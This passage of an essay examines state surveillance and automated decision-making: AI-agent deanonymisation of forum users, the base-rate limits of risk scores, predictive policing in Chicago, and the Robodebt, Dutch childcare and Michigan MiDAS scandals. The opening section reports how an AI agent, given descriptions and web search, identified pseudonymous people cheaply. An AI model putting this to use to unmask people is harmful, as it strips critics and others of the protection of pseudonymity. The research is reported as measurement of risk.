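### Identifying people from what they write

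Public posts are easy to collect, but many people write under pseudonyms. Pseudonyms used to protect them because identifying an author could take a skilled investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues measured how much of that protection remains against software that identifies authors. They report precision, the share of the software's identifications that are correct, and recall, the share of identifiable people whom it correctly identifies.

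The researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each person and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67 percent. It misidentified 25 and declined to name nearly all the others, so 90 percent of its identifications were correct. Each person cost $1 to $4 to investigate. If a human investigator paid $50 an hour needed two hours per person, the work would cost 25 to 100 times as much, a difference well above Bankston and Soltani's tenfold threshold.

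The researchers also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists, published by the AI company Anthropic. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. These figures are less certain because the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

Three larger tests compared a language-model system with an older statistical method that other researchers had developed to match anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews. In some tests, the researchers split one person's posts into two artificial accounts, so they knew the two accounts belonged to the same person.

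| Test | Accounts to match | Possible matches | Recall at 99% precision | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit posts at least a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | about a third | near 0% |

The score for the film forums was low because, for almost half of the users, only one film appeared in both sets of posts. At 90 percent precision, recall was 3.1 percent for those users and 48.1 percent for people with ten or more films in common, so people who post a lot under one name are much easier to find.

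The tests probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who has publicly linked two accounts wasn't trying hard to hide, and the two halves of one account are more alike than accounts that a person deliberately keeps separate. Every account in the table's tests also had a true match among the candidates, which would rarely happen in a search of the whole internet.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the software could find about 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. Among a million accounts, that would mean finding nine of the 100 true matches while wrongly naming only about one person. This estimate is fragile because the test included just 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if the software made no errors on those, it could still make several hundred per million.

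Searching a small group is easier. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90 percent precision was 68.3 percent with 1,000 candidates and 55.2 percent with 89,000. So a ministry that wants to know which of its employees runs a critical account has a better chance than an agency searching everyone, and it may already have samples of their writing.

### Whether more data buries the analysts

Surveillance has often produced more material than anyone could use. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) draws on his reporting on the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The NSA had spent billions of dollars on mass collection, but the only success it could show Congress was catching one $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. London is full of cameras, but hardly anyone watches the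 recordings. Ball argues that AI has removed this limit, because software can now analyse the material as it arrives.

The falling price of reading supports him, but it doesn't show that agencies have become better at finding terrorists, and they disclose too little for outsiders to tell. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said their agencies used AI to summarise, generate ideas and find key information in large amounts of data. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* draws on leaks, procurement notices and public statements to conclude that agencies probably also use it to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. This is an informed inference, because the agencies have published no record of such uses comparable to Flock's search logs. Privacy International also found that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many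 of its AI rules.

The objection is strongest when an agency is looking for a few hidden plotters, because false alarms can easily outnumber the plotters and each one takes time to check. It is much weaker when officials already know whom they want. The officer who typed in the Tennessee plate did not have to look through billions of other scans, and a larger database made the car easier to find. Political critics also far outnumber terrorists, so software that looks for critics will return a higher proportion of correct names. An office that is only deciding whom to inspect, question or refuse a visa can use such a list even if some of the names are wrong.

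## Predicting what individuals will do

A list of likely critics or fraudsters is a set of predictions about the people on it. An office with linked files and cheap surveillance has more leads than its staff can follow up, so it may use risk scores to choose among them. In the hypothetical housing case, a model gave the claimant a high risk score and the benefits system suspended her payment, although she had done nothing wrong.

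### How an office builds a risk score

Each past claim that the model learns from needs a label, a record of the outcome the office wants to predict. Most undetected fraud leaves no record, so the label usually shows only whether an investigator found fraud. After training, the model scores new claims, and the office flags every claim that scores above a chosen threshold.

In logistic regression, a common type of model, each feature multiplies the odds of fraud by a fixed amount. Suppose a claimant with no unusual features has a 1 percent chance of being labelled a fraudster, or odds of 1 to 99. A payroll record that contradicts the claim multiplies those odds by 5, a car that often spends the night at a second address multiplies them by 3, and a recent change in working hours doubles them. If all three apply to the woman in the housing case, her odds are 30 to 99, a probability of about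 23 percent, and an office with a threshold of 20 percent flags her.

But the payroll record belongs to someone else. Without it, her odds would have been 6 to 99, a probability of a little under 6 percent, and the office would have left her alone. More complex models can account for how features interact, but they also treat a wrongly linked record as a fact about her.

### When the label records something else

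Police rarely know who has committed a crime, so their models are often trained to predict arrests instead. Suppose 5 percent of the residents of each of two districts commit a certain offence. Police patrol one district heavily and arrest 40 percent of its offenders, but only 10 percent of those in the other. A model trained on the arrest records will estimate that 2 percent of residents offend in the first district and 0.5 percent in the second, so it will rate people in the first as four times as risky, although both groups offend at the same rate.

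Checking the model against new arrests would not reveal the mistake, because the new records have the same bias. If police respond to the scores by sending even more patrols to the first district, the next set of records will exaggerate the difference further. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) treats such problems as questions of validity, social scientists' term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

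Chicago's police used risk models from 2012 to 2019 to predict who would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the department scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, 399,412 people by July 2018. Someone arrested for a nonviolent misdemeanour could therefore have a score, while a gunshot victim with no arrest record had none. The models counted arrests even if the courts had dismissed the charges or acquitted the person. Because the label covered both victims and offenders, officers could not tell from a high score whether a person was at risk of shooting someone or of being shot.

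*Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a screening tool in Pennsylvania that helped determine which families needed child welfare assistance. Black families were more likely to be referred, sometimes over events as minor as a missed doctor's appointment, so they were likely to be overrepresented in the data.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even with perfect labels, most of the people an office flags may be innocent. The share of flags that are correct depends on three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of the population that has the trait. The detection rate, d, is the share of those people whom the model flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. Then:

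share of flags that are correct = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose 10 million people receive a benefit and 1 percent of them, or 100,000, commit fraud. A model that detects 80 percent of the fraudsters flags 80,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9.9 million honest recipients, that adds 495,000 people. Only about 14 percent of the flags are correct, and the model still misses 20,000 fraudsters.

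The table shows what happens when the base rate or the threshold changes. Its detection and false positive rates are invented.

| Case | Base rate | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 80% | 5% | 80,000 | 495,000 | 14% |
| Rarer fraud | 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 8,000 | 499,500 | 1.6% |
| More common fraud | 10% | 80% | 5% | 800,000 | 450,000 | 64% |
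| Stricter threshold | 1% | 50% | 1% | 50,000 | 99,000 | 34% |
| Looser threshold | 1% | 95% | 20% | 95,000 | 1,980,000 | 5% |

Setting the threshold involves the same trade-off as in record linkage. If 1 percent of people are fraudsters, a model that detects 80 percent of them needs a false positive rate of about 0.8 percent for even half its flags to be correct.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The model in the original example classifies about 95 percent of recipients correctly, but a model that never flagged anyone would classify 99 percent correctly and catch no fraud.

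Differences in the base rate also make it easy to oversell a model. Investigators usually open files that already look suspicious, so fraud may turn up in 10 percent of their past cases even if only 1 percent of all recipients commit it. A supplier who tests the model on those cases could truthfully report that 64 percent of its flags were correct. If the office then ran the model on every recipient and its error rates stayed the same, only 14 percent of its flags would be correct.

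### How predictable people's lives are

The detection and false positive rates depend on how well the records predict what people will do. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised and reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The 160 teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 American families, collected between a child's birth and ninth birthday. They also received the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the other half. The six outcomes included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had faced eviction.

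The organisers measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for every family. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They did only somewhat better than a four-variable model, which used three facts about the mother when the child was born and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The entries' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

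Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, in case the six outcomes were an unlucky choice. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the chosen model predicted no better than guessing the average. The median gain in R² over a single-variable model was 0.01.

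Household income (R² of 0.53) and whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent (R² of 0.63) were much easier to predict. Income and marriage often stay the same for years, so earlier records help predict them. Predicting a change is harder. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families to find out why predictions go wrong. Cantrell and colleagues cite that work to support the point that a longer forecast leaves more time for small differences to widen and for important events to intervene.

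Public agencies often have far more cases than these surveys, and many predict only weeks or months ahead instead of six years. Both differences should make prediction easier. But their records may contain less information about each person, and a model trained on last year's claims has to work on next year's, which may differ.

A Dutch contest tested whether a much larger dataset would solve the problem. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, asked 147 researchers to predict which adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some of the researchers could use linked government registers covering work, income, housing, family and social networks, and train models on data from about 4 million people. Their best model identified 64 percent of the people who had a child, and 55 percent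 of the people it predicted would have one did.

The best model trained on survey data, with known outcomes for fewer than 1,000 people, identified 66 percent of the people who had a child, and 91 percent of its positive predictions were correct. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76, compared with 0.59 for the register model. Part of this advantage came from a higher base rate, since 22 percent of the survey sample had a child, compared with 15 percent in the registers. When the researchers reduced the survey's base rate to 15 percent, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, which was still no worse than the register model's.

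The survey asked people whether they intended to have a child, and a simple model that used only their answers scored 0.64. But a benefits office can't learn much by asking claimants whether they intend to commit fraud. Training the register model on more than about 100,000 people improved it little. Linking more files therefore gives an office more to act on, but may not help it predict much better what a person will do.

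Chance explains part of the difficulty. Sivak and colleagues simulated the randomness of conception, pregnancy and failed contraception, and estimated that even a model with perfect information on everything else could score at most 0.88 to 0.96 on the register data. The best model scored well below that, so better data or methods could still help. One entry used a language model fine-tuned on written accounts of people's lives. It scored 0.57, slightly below the winner, which used an older technique that combines many decision trees. The contest ended in October 2024, and current language models are much stronger.

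Language models may make better predictions about people when given something those people wrote. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports encouraging results from essays by Britons born in 1958, but cautions that they may not apply to today's pupils. If such results do apply today, easy access to people's messages would help with prediction as well as surveillance.

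Fraud also differs from the outcomes in these contests because it is already happening when the office calculates the score, and it may have left traces in a bank record or tenancy file. The contests therefore don't prove that a fraud model can't work, but they are a reason to demand evidence that it does.

### Results in Chicago, Wisconsin and Amsterdam

An accurate score helps people only if somebody knows what to do with it. In March 2013, Chicago's police put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List. The model behind the list used two inputs: how many of a person's associates (people arrested with them) had later become homicide victims, and how many of their associates' associates had.

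*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the list for the research organisation RAND. The police would not randomise who went on it, so the researchers drew a comparison group from 17,754 other people with similar links, giving more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list. People on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. They were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, perhaps because some officers used the list to find suspects in unsolved cases.

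Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list appeared. But when the researchers repeated the calculation with false starting dates, they also found declines, so the list probably wasn't the cause. The police had hardly tried to use the list to prevent violence. District commanders received no specific guidance on what to do for the people listed, and more than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers observed at management meetings did not mention the list. The study therefore gives little reason to think that well-designed help for the people listed would fail.

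Wisconsin's education department has produced more accurate scores for a more benign purpose. Its early-warning system, launched in 2012, estimates each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that nearly 97 percent of pupils rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70 percent of those rated high-risk and about 90 percent of pupils statewide. Most high-risk pupils still graduated on time, but the share who didn't was about three times the statewide share.

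To find out whether the system helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the thresholds between risk categories, who should otherwise be much alike. They estimated that being placed in a higher-risk category raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 percent, but the margin of error ran from a 2 percent fall to a 12 percent rise, so the system may have had no effect.

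Perdomo and colleagues also found that the state could probably do as well without scoring individual children. Once a model included facts about a pupil's school and district, adding test scores, absences and other personal details improved it only slightly. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting whole schools or districts would also be "much more actionable". The finding depends on how segregated Wisconsin's schools are, and the researchers warn against assuming that it holds in a place like New York City. Where it holds, the government can direct help to the right children without keeping a risk score on each one.

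Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud soon after a scandal over childcare benefits brought down the Dutch government. Its system, Smart Check, is one of the six that Sania and colleagues compared. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which describes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city found bias in testing, revised the model, and tried the new version on live welfare applications. Some biases remained, including one against women. The city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective and abandoned it.

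Amsterdam had spent heavily and followed recommended practice, so the failure is hard to blame on carelessness. The case also shows why a pilot is useful. If the city had relied on testing alone, it would have deployed a biased model that had passed its fairness tests.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make the broadest case against such systems in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024). "Predictive optimization" is their term for software that uses machine learning to predict people's futures and bases decisions about them on the predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems and tested the developers' claims of accuracy, efficiency and fairness against a set of objections.

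Several of these objections have already come up. Labels may not measure what officials care about, models may be used on people unlike those in their training data, and many social outcomes are hard to predict. A good prediction may also fail to show which action would help, as happened in Chicago. Wang and her co-authors argue that technical adjustments cannot fully correct differences in how well a model works for different groups. People may change their behaviour to get a better score without changing what the score is supposed to measure. Giving people a real chance to contest decisions takes staff time, which reduces the savings that justified the software. Wang's team found that the objections applied to all eight systems and that redesign could not easily remove them, so they want developers to have to show that a system is not harmful.

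Supporters of scoring reply that somebody has to make these decisions, and that people are often worse at it than formulas. A 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 56 years of psychological research comparing clinical judgement with statistical formulas, and found that the formulas were about 13 percent more accurate in the most rigorous studies. Field trials in policing by Mohler and colleagues (2015) offer some support too. A model that forecast where crime would occur predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a dedicated analyst. Patrols that followed the model's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, while patrols that followed the analyst's had no significant effect. Saunders and colleagues point out that developers of the software co-wrote that study, and that another experiment found no reduction in property crime. Both studies tested forecasts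 about places, not individuals.

The reply is persuasive when an office must choose particular people and would otherwise rely on a hunch. If an inspector can visit only 200 restaurants, a tested formula is probably better than the inspector's intuition. The reply is less persuasive when the office could avoid judging individuals, for example by auditing at random or giving extra money to struggling schools. Comparisons of formulas with human judgement also usually score both against the same recorded outcomes. If those records are biased, the formula may score higher because it reproduces the bias more closely.

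A single model can also repeat the same mistake everywhere. Two caseworkers may disagree about an unusual claimant, which is unfair but gives the claimant a second chance. Buying a different model may not provide that chance, because it can make the same mistake. In the Dutch contest, the five best register models all missed the same 21 percent of the people who had a child.

### How a weak score still gives an office power

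Suppose the benefits office in the earlier example can investigate 20,000 people a year. With the same staff and legal powers, it will find about 200 fraudsters if it picks people at random and about 2,800 if it picks from those the model flags. Each investigator finds nearly 14 times as many fraudsters with the model, even though 86 percent of the people it flags have not committed fraud. This is good for taxpayers if the office is looking for fraud, but an office looking for critics would benefit in the same way.

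The other 17,200 people have done nothing wrong, but they may have to produce bank statements, answer questions or wait for their money. Katyal reports that the legal scholar Aziz Huq distinguishes between using AI to choose whom to investigate and using it in place of a judicial determination. A score that is wrong six times out of seven would be indefensible as a verdict, but it is easier to defend as a way to choose whom to investigate, because an investigator is supposed to clear the innocent afterwards. Huq also argues that constitutional rules do little to limit the resulting problems of equality, due process and privacy.

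A score also gives officials a reason to act that sounds more objective than suspicion. From March 2015, Chicago's arrest reports referred to people's scores, and the police sometimes sent prosecutors records that contained them. A high score could contribute to someone receiving an official warning. If that person was arrested again, prosecutors could then bring harsher charges, even if the first arrest had not led to a conviction. Yet the police department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Some officers also misunderstood them. One intelligence officer told the inspector general that everyone with a score was a gang member, but the department's own data identified 16.3 percent as confirmed members.

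Scores can also move discretion from the staff who meet people to whoever sets the threshold. Going from the stricter threshold in the table to the looser one raises the number of people flagged from 149,000 to about 2.1 million, and the change requires no agreement from caseworkers or vote by a legislature. A manager could also lower the threshold for one district or one kind of claimant, and the people affected would think they had just been unlucky.

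Chicago police headquarters had discretion over who went on its list, even though a model ranked the names. Staff were supposed to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each district and everyone above a fixed score, but they changed the selection, so the 426 people listed were not simply those with the highest scores. District commanders could then decide what to do about them. The list let headquarters direct attention to particular people, while the formula made the choice look more mechanical than it was.

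Putting the rule into software can also make it easier to check. A caseworker's hunches leave little evidence, but Amsterdam could respond to a public records request by releasing several versions of its model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. Outsiders could then test the city's claims. Chicago changed its models too fast for this kind of check. When RAND published its evaluation of the first version, the police announced they were already using the fifth, and neither they nor RAND ever evaluated versions two to five.

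## Automated decisions and the burden of contesting them

A risk score does limited harm if an investigator checks each case before the office acts. Many offices skip that check because they bought the software to save investigators' time. They rely instead on automated decisions, which either come straight from the software or come from an official who adopts its output. When a decision is wrong, an innocent person must discover the mistake, prove it and get it reversed, often while the office is already collecting money from her.

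### From a flag to a debt

Suppose the office in the invented housing case suspects it has overpaid the claimant. Under an older procedure, the office needed evidence before it could claim a debt, so a caseworker would read her file, call her and, if the figures still did not match, ask her employer for its pay records.

An automated procedure can reverse this order. Software sends her a notice that her declared income differs from the payroll file and gives her three weeks to explain. If she doesn't reply, the software makes a default finding, which means it accepts the payroll figure and records a debt. The office then starts taking money from her benefit or tax refund to recover the debt, and she may appeal.

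Some people who ignore such notices have cheated, but others have moved, can't use the website or don't understand what the office wants. The statute may still require the office to prove the debt, but in practice the claimant has to disprove it, and she may be less able to do that than the office is. The payroll record in this case belongs to another woman, so the claimant would have to prove that she never held that job, while the office could probably settle the matter with one phone call to the employer.

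A decision is even harder to contest if the notice gives no reasons. Katyal describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities who received support through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. After a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm, her funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to stay in her family home. She sued in federal court, which few people in her position can do, and won because the contractor had not disclosed the factors in the algorithm or given an individual reason for the result.

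### Why appeals miss most errors

Suppose an agency makes 500,000 automated decisions a year and gets 20 percent of them wrong. If one in ten of the 100,000 wrongly treated people appeals, the tribunal receives 10,000 cases a year, and the other 90,000 errors never reach it. The tribunal can hear 4,000 cases a year, so the backlog grows by 6,000 a year. After three years, 18,000 people are waiting, and anyone who appeals then will wait four and a half years.

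| Change | Wrong decisions | Appeals | Yearly growth in backlog | Errors nobody contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 90,000 |
| Tribunal can hear 12,000 cases | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 90,000 |
| Three in ten wrongly treated people appeal | 100,000 | 30,000 | 26,000 | 70,000 |
| Agency halves its error rate | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 45,000 |

Tripling the tribunal's capacity clears the queue but does not reduce the number of uncontested errors. Encouraging more people to appeal reduces those errors but makes the queue much longer. Only better initial decisions reduce both. The calculation also favors the agency because it assumes that nobody appeals a correct decision. If 1 percent of the 400,000 people treated correctly did appeal, their cases alone would use up the tribunal's capacity.

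The agency may have little reason to reduce its errors. If each uncontested error takes $2,000 from somebody, the agency gains $180 million a year, and it may record the money as recovered fraud.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with the annual pay their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient did not explain why, software spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period, but the law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

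In an invented example, a casual worker earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job, and correctly declares no income while she receives benefits in the second half. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight, the office appears to have overpaid her by A$350 in each of 13 fortnights. She owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of A$4,550, which the scheme's 10 percent penalty raises to A$5,005.

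According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials had matched these records for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to review by hand. After the full launch in September 2016, the government sent 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The government deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the notices to push people online.

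In the Robodebt pilots, only about 40 percent of people had made contact. According to an extract in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, officials could therefore have expected 60 percent of the planned reviews to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the new online system, had debts based on averaging. People still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before automatic deductions began.

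Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The next year's proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Once the scheme was running, tribunal members repeatedly set aside individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them.

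The department responded in a similar way when a woman named Masterton took it to the Federal Court in 2019. It recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. An agency that uses this tactic can keep applying its rule even if it loses every appeal. The government changed its position only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November it stopped relying on averaged tax data alone, and in settling a second case, *Amato*, it accepted a court declaration consistent with that advice.

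The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It had expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) put total repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion, and reported the inquiry's finding that the scheme had caused multiple suicides. A court approved the latest compensation, A$475 million, on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who want an individual assessment will not be paid until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the government gave up averaging.

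Holding officials responsible has been slow too. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six people the commission investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled another department while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other misled the Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government. The commission referred neither for prosecution because key admissions they had made to it could not be used in a criminal trial.

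### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and could reclaim it later. When parliament wrote the rules for such benefits, the Council of State, which advises on legislation and is also the country's highest general administrative court, recommended a hardship clause that would allow exceptions in extreme cases. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by the Dutch House of Representatives, recounts that the cabinet refused because the tax authority had so many benefits to pay that it was supposed to handle them mechanically, and exceptions would disrupt that.

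Officials then applied an "all or nothing" rule. If a parent had failed to pay part of her own contribution, or had made some other error, officials set her allowance for the whole year to zero. A parent who had received €10,000 and left €100 of her contribution unpaid could have to repay all €10,000. If officials thought a parent had probably acted with malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan and demanded the money in 24 equal monthly instalments, about €417 each in this example. Parents who couldn't pay might lose their car or home.

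A self-learning model, trained on correct and incorrect applications, picked out suspicious ones for staff to check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority later found the model discriminatory because it took into account whether applicants had Dutch citizenship. In separate operations against childcare agencies suspected of fraud, officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents before investigating them individually. The benefits department also had a financial reason to be strict, because from 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, which it had to earn back every year by reducing incorrect payments.

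The algorithm was therefore only partly to blame for the affair. One witness at the later parliamentary hearings insisted that these "were not automated decisions" (NL Times, *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*, 2023). The model selected which files officials would open, but the ruinous debt came from the repayment rule, which judges upheld for years.

The National Ombudsman reported on the treatment of 232 families in August 2017, and journalists exposed the wider scandal in 2018. The Council of State stopped supporting the "all or nothing" approach on 23 October 2019, and the government fell in 2021. By then, social workers had removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), though that figure doesn't show how many removals the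 debts caused. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second inquiry, by the Dutch House of Representatives, blamed parliament, the executive and the courts, and warned that the underlying patterns persisted.

Compensation has produced errors in the opposite direction. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that 68,376 people came forward, and about 44,000 received at least €30,000 each. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) reports that the newspaper NRC, drawing on seven sources and internal documents, found that at least 20,000 of these recipients were not victims. The government had accepted parents' word that the tax authority cut off their allowance without sending a letter, and politicians blocked officials from using records showing that many letters had been sent. If NRC is right, the mistake cost at least €600 million.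 The finance ministry replied that nobody could establish the number without reassessing every file.

The government's choice is understandable, since it had spent years disbelieving parents and did not want to do so again. But the choice shows how hard mass decisions are to undo once nobody trusts the agency's records. NL Times' *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene* (2025) reports that a committee had already warned that full redress might take 15 to 20 years.

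### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it could spread a worker's pay evenly over a period, so that someone who had earned it all before losing a job seemed to have worked while claiming benefits. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the person did not reply within ten days, the system could automatically find that they had committed fraud.

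That finding had much worse consequences than a finding of ordinary overpayment. The state could demand repayment of the benefits, a penalty of four times their value, and 12 percent interest, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. On $3,000 of benefits, the demand would be $15,000 before interest.

Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports the state unemployment agency's review of its fraud findings up to August 2015. Software alone had produced 40,195 findings, of which 85 percent were wrong. Another 22,589 had involved some human work, and 44 percent of those were wrong. In total, the agency made about 44,000 false findings in less than two years.

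Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. The legislature later barred it from finding fraud solely because a computer had identified a discrepancy. The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

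None of the three schemes needed advanced AI to cause harm. Robodebt's central calculation was a division, and the "all or nothing" rule didn't need a computer. The Dutch selection model learned from data, but it was used only to select people for checks. A current language model could identify from a payslip that somebody had worked for only six months, so it might well have prevented many of the Australian and Michigan errors. It would not have helped people whose payslips the office never asked for. Default findings, early recovery and harsh penalties are procedural choices that a government can make however good its software is.

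### What human reviewers catch

The usual remedy is to require human review of a machine's output before or after it takes effect. Review seems to have helped in Michigan, where the error rate was about half as high when people took part. But the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, and the 44 percent error rate with human review is still terrible for accusations of fraud.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, describes three Dutch experiments on how people use algorithmic advice. Participants made decisions about schoolteachers' contracts after seeing a prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. The 605 participants in the first experiment were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, and the later experiments confirmed this.

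In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the advice came from software or an expert. A reviewer who did this would correct some errors but let through those that fit a prejudice. The pattern did not appear among the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the benefits scandal, then in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

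*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested how 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

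*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment before deciding on bail. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge. This is evidence against full automation and against the hope that a person with a score will do better than either alone. The trial covered one court and an old, simple scoring tool, so it is weak evidence of what a current model could add.

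Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight expected of them. Green also argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse, because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets an agency blame the reviewer. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, show by experiment that its form of oversight works, and win approval in a public process.

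Working conditions matter at least as much as psychology. An agency needs about 150 full-time reviewers to spend half an hour on each of 500,000 decisions a year. With ten reviewers, each decision gets two minutes. Reviewers also need permission to check the system's results and disagree with them, or their approval is only a formality. A whistleblower said that Robodebt staff "are not allowed to check" the system's results against evidence people had already supplied, according to extracts published by Self Employed Australia.

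The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the rules their software applies, explain them in plain language and offer a clear route to review. It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Two further proposals address the failures described above most directly. The first is that agencies stop recovering a debt while a person disputes it, unless a statute expressly allows recovery to continue. Delay would then hold up the agency's own collection. The second is that important tribunal rulings be made public, which would make it harder for an agency to lose the same argument repeatedly without anyone noticing.

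AI could help with this kind of check. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that courts, legislators and the public could use it to query records too large for them to read. He proposes that agencies keep a file on each model's purpose, testing and versions, and go through a new public process when an update effectively changes the rule. Judges would defer to an agency only if it had audited its systems properly. Such an audit could have found the averaging error for everyone at once, without waiting for each person to appeal. But it depends on the agency handing over honest records, and Australian officials misled an Ombudsman who had asked for their records.

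### Perfect enforcement

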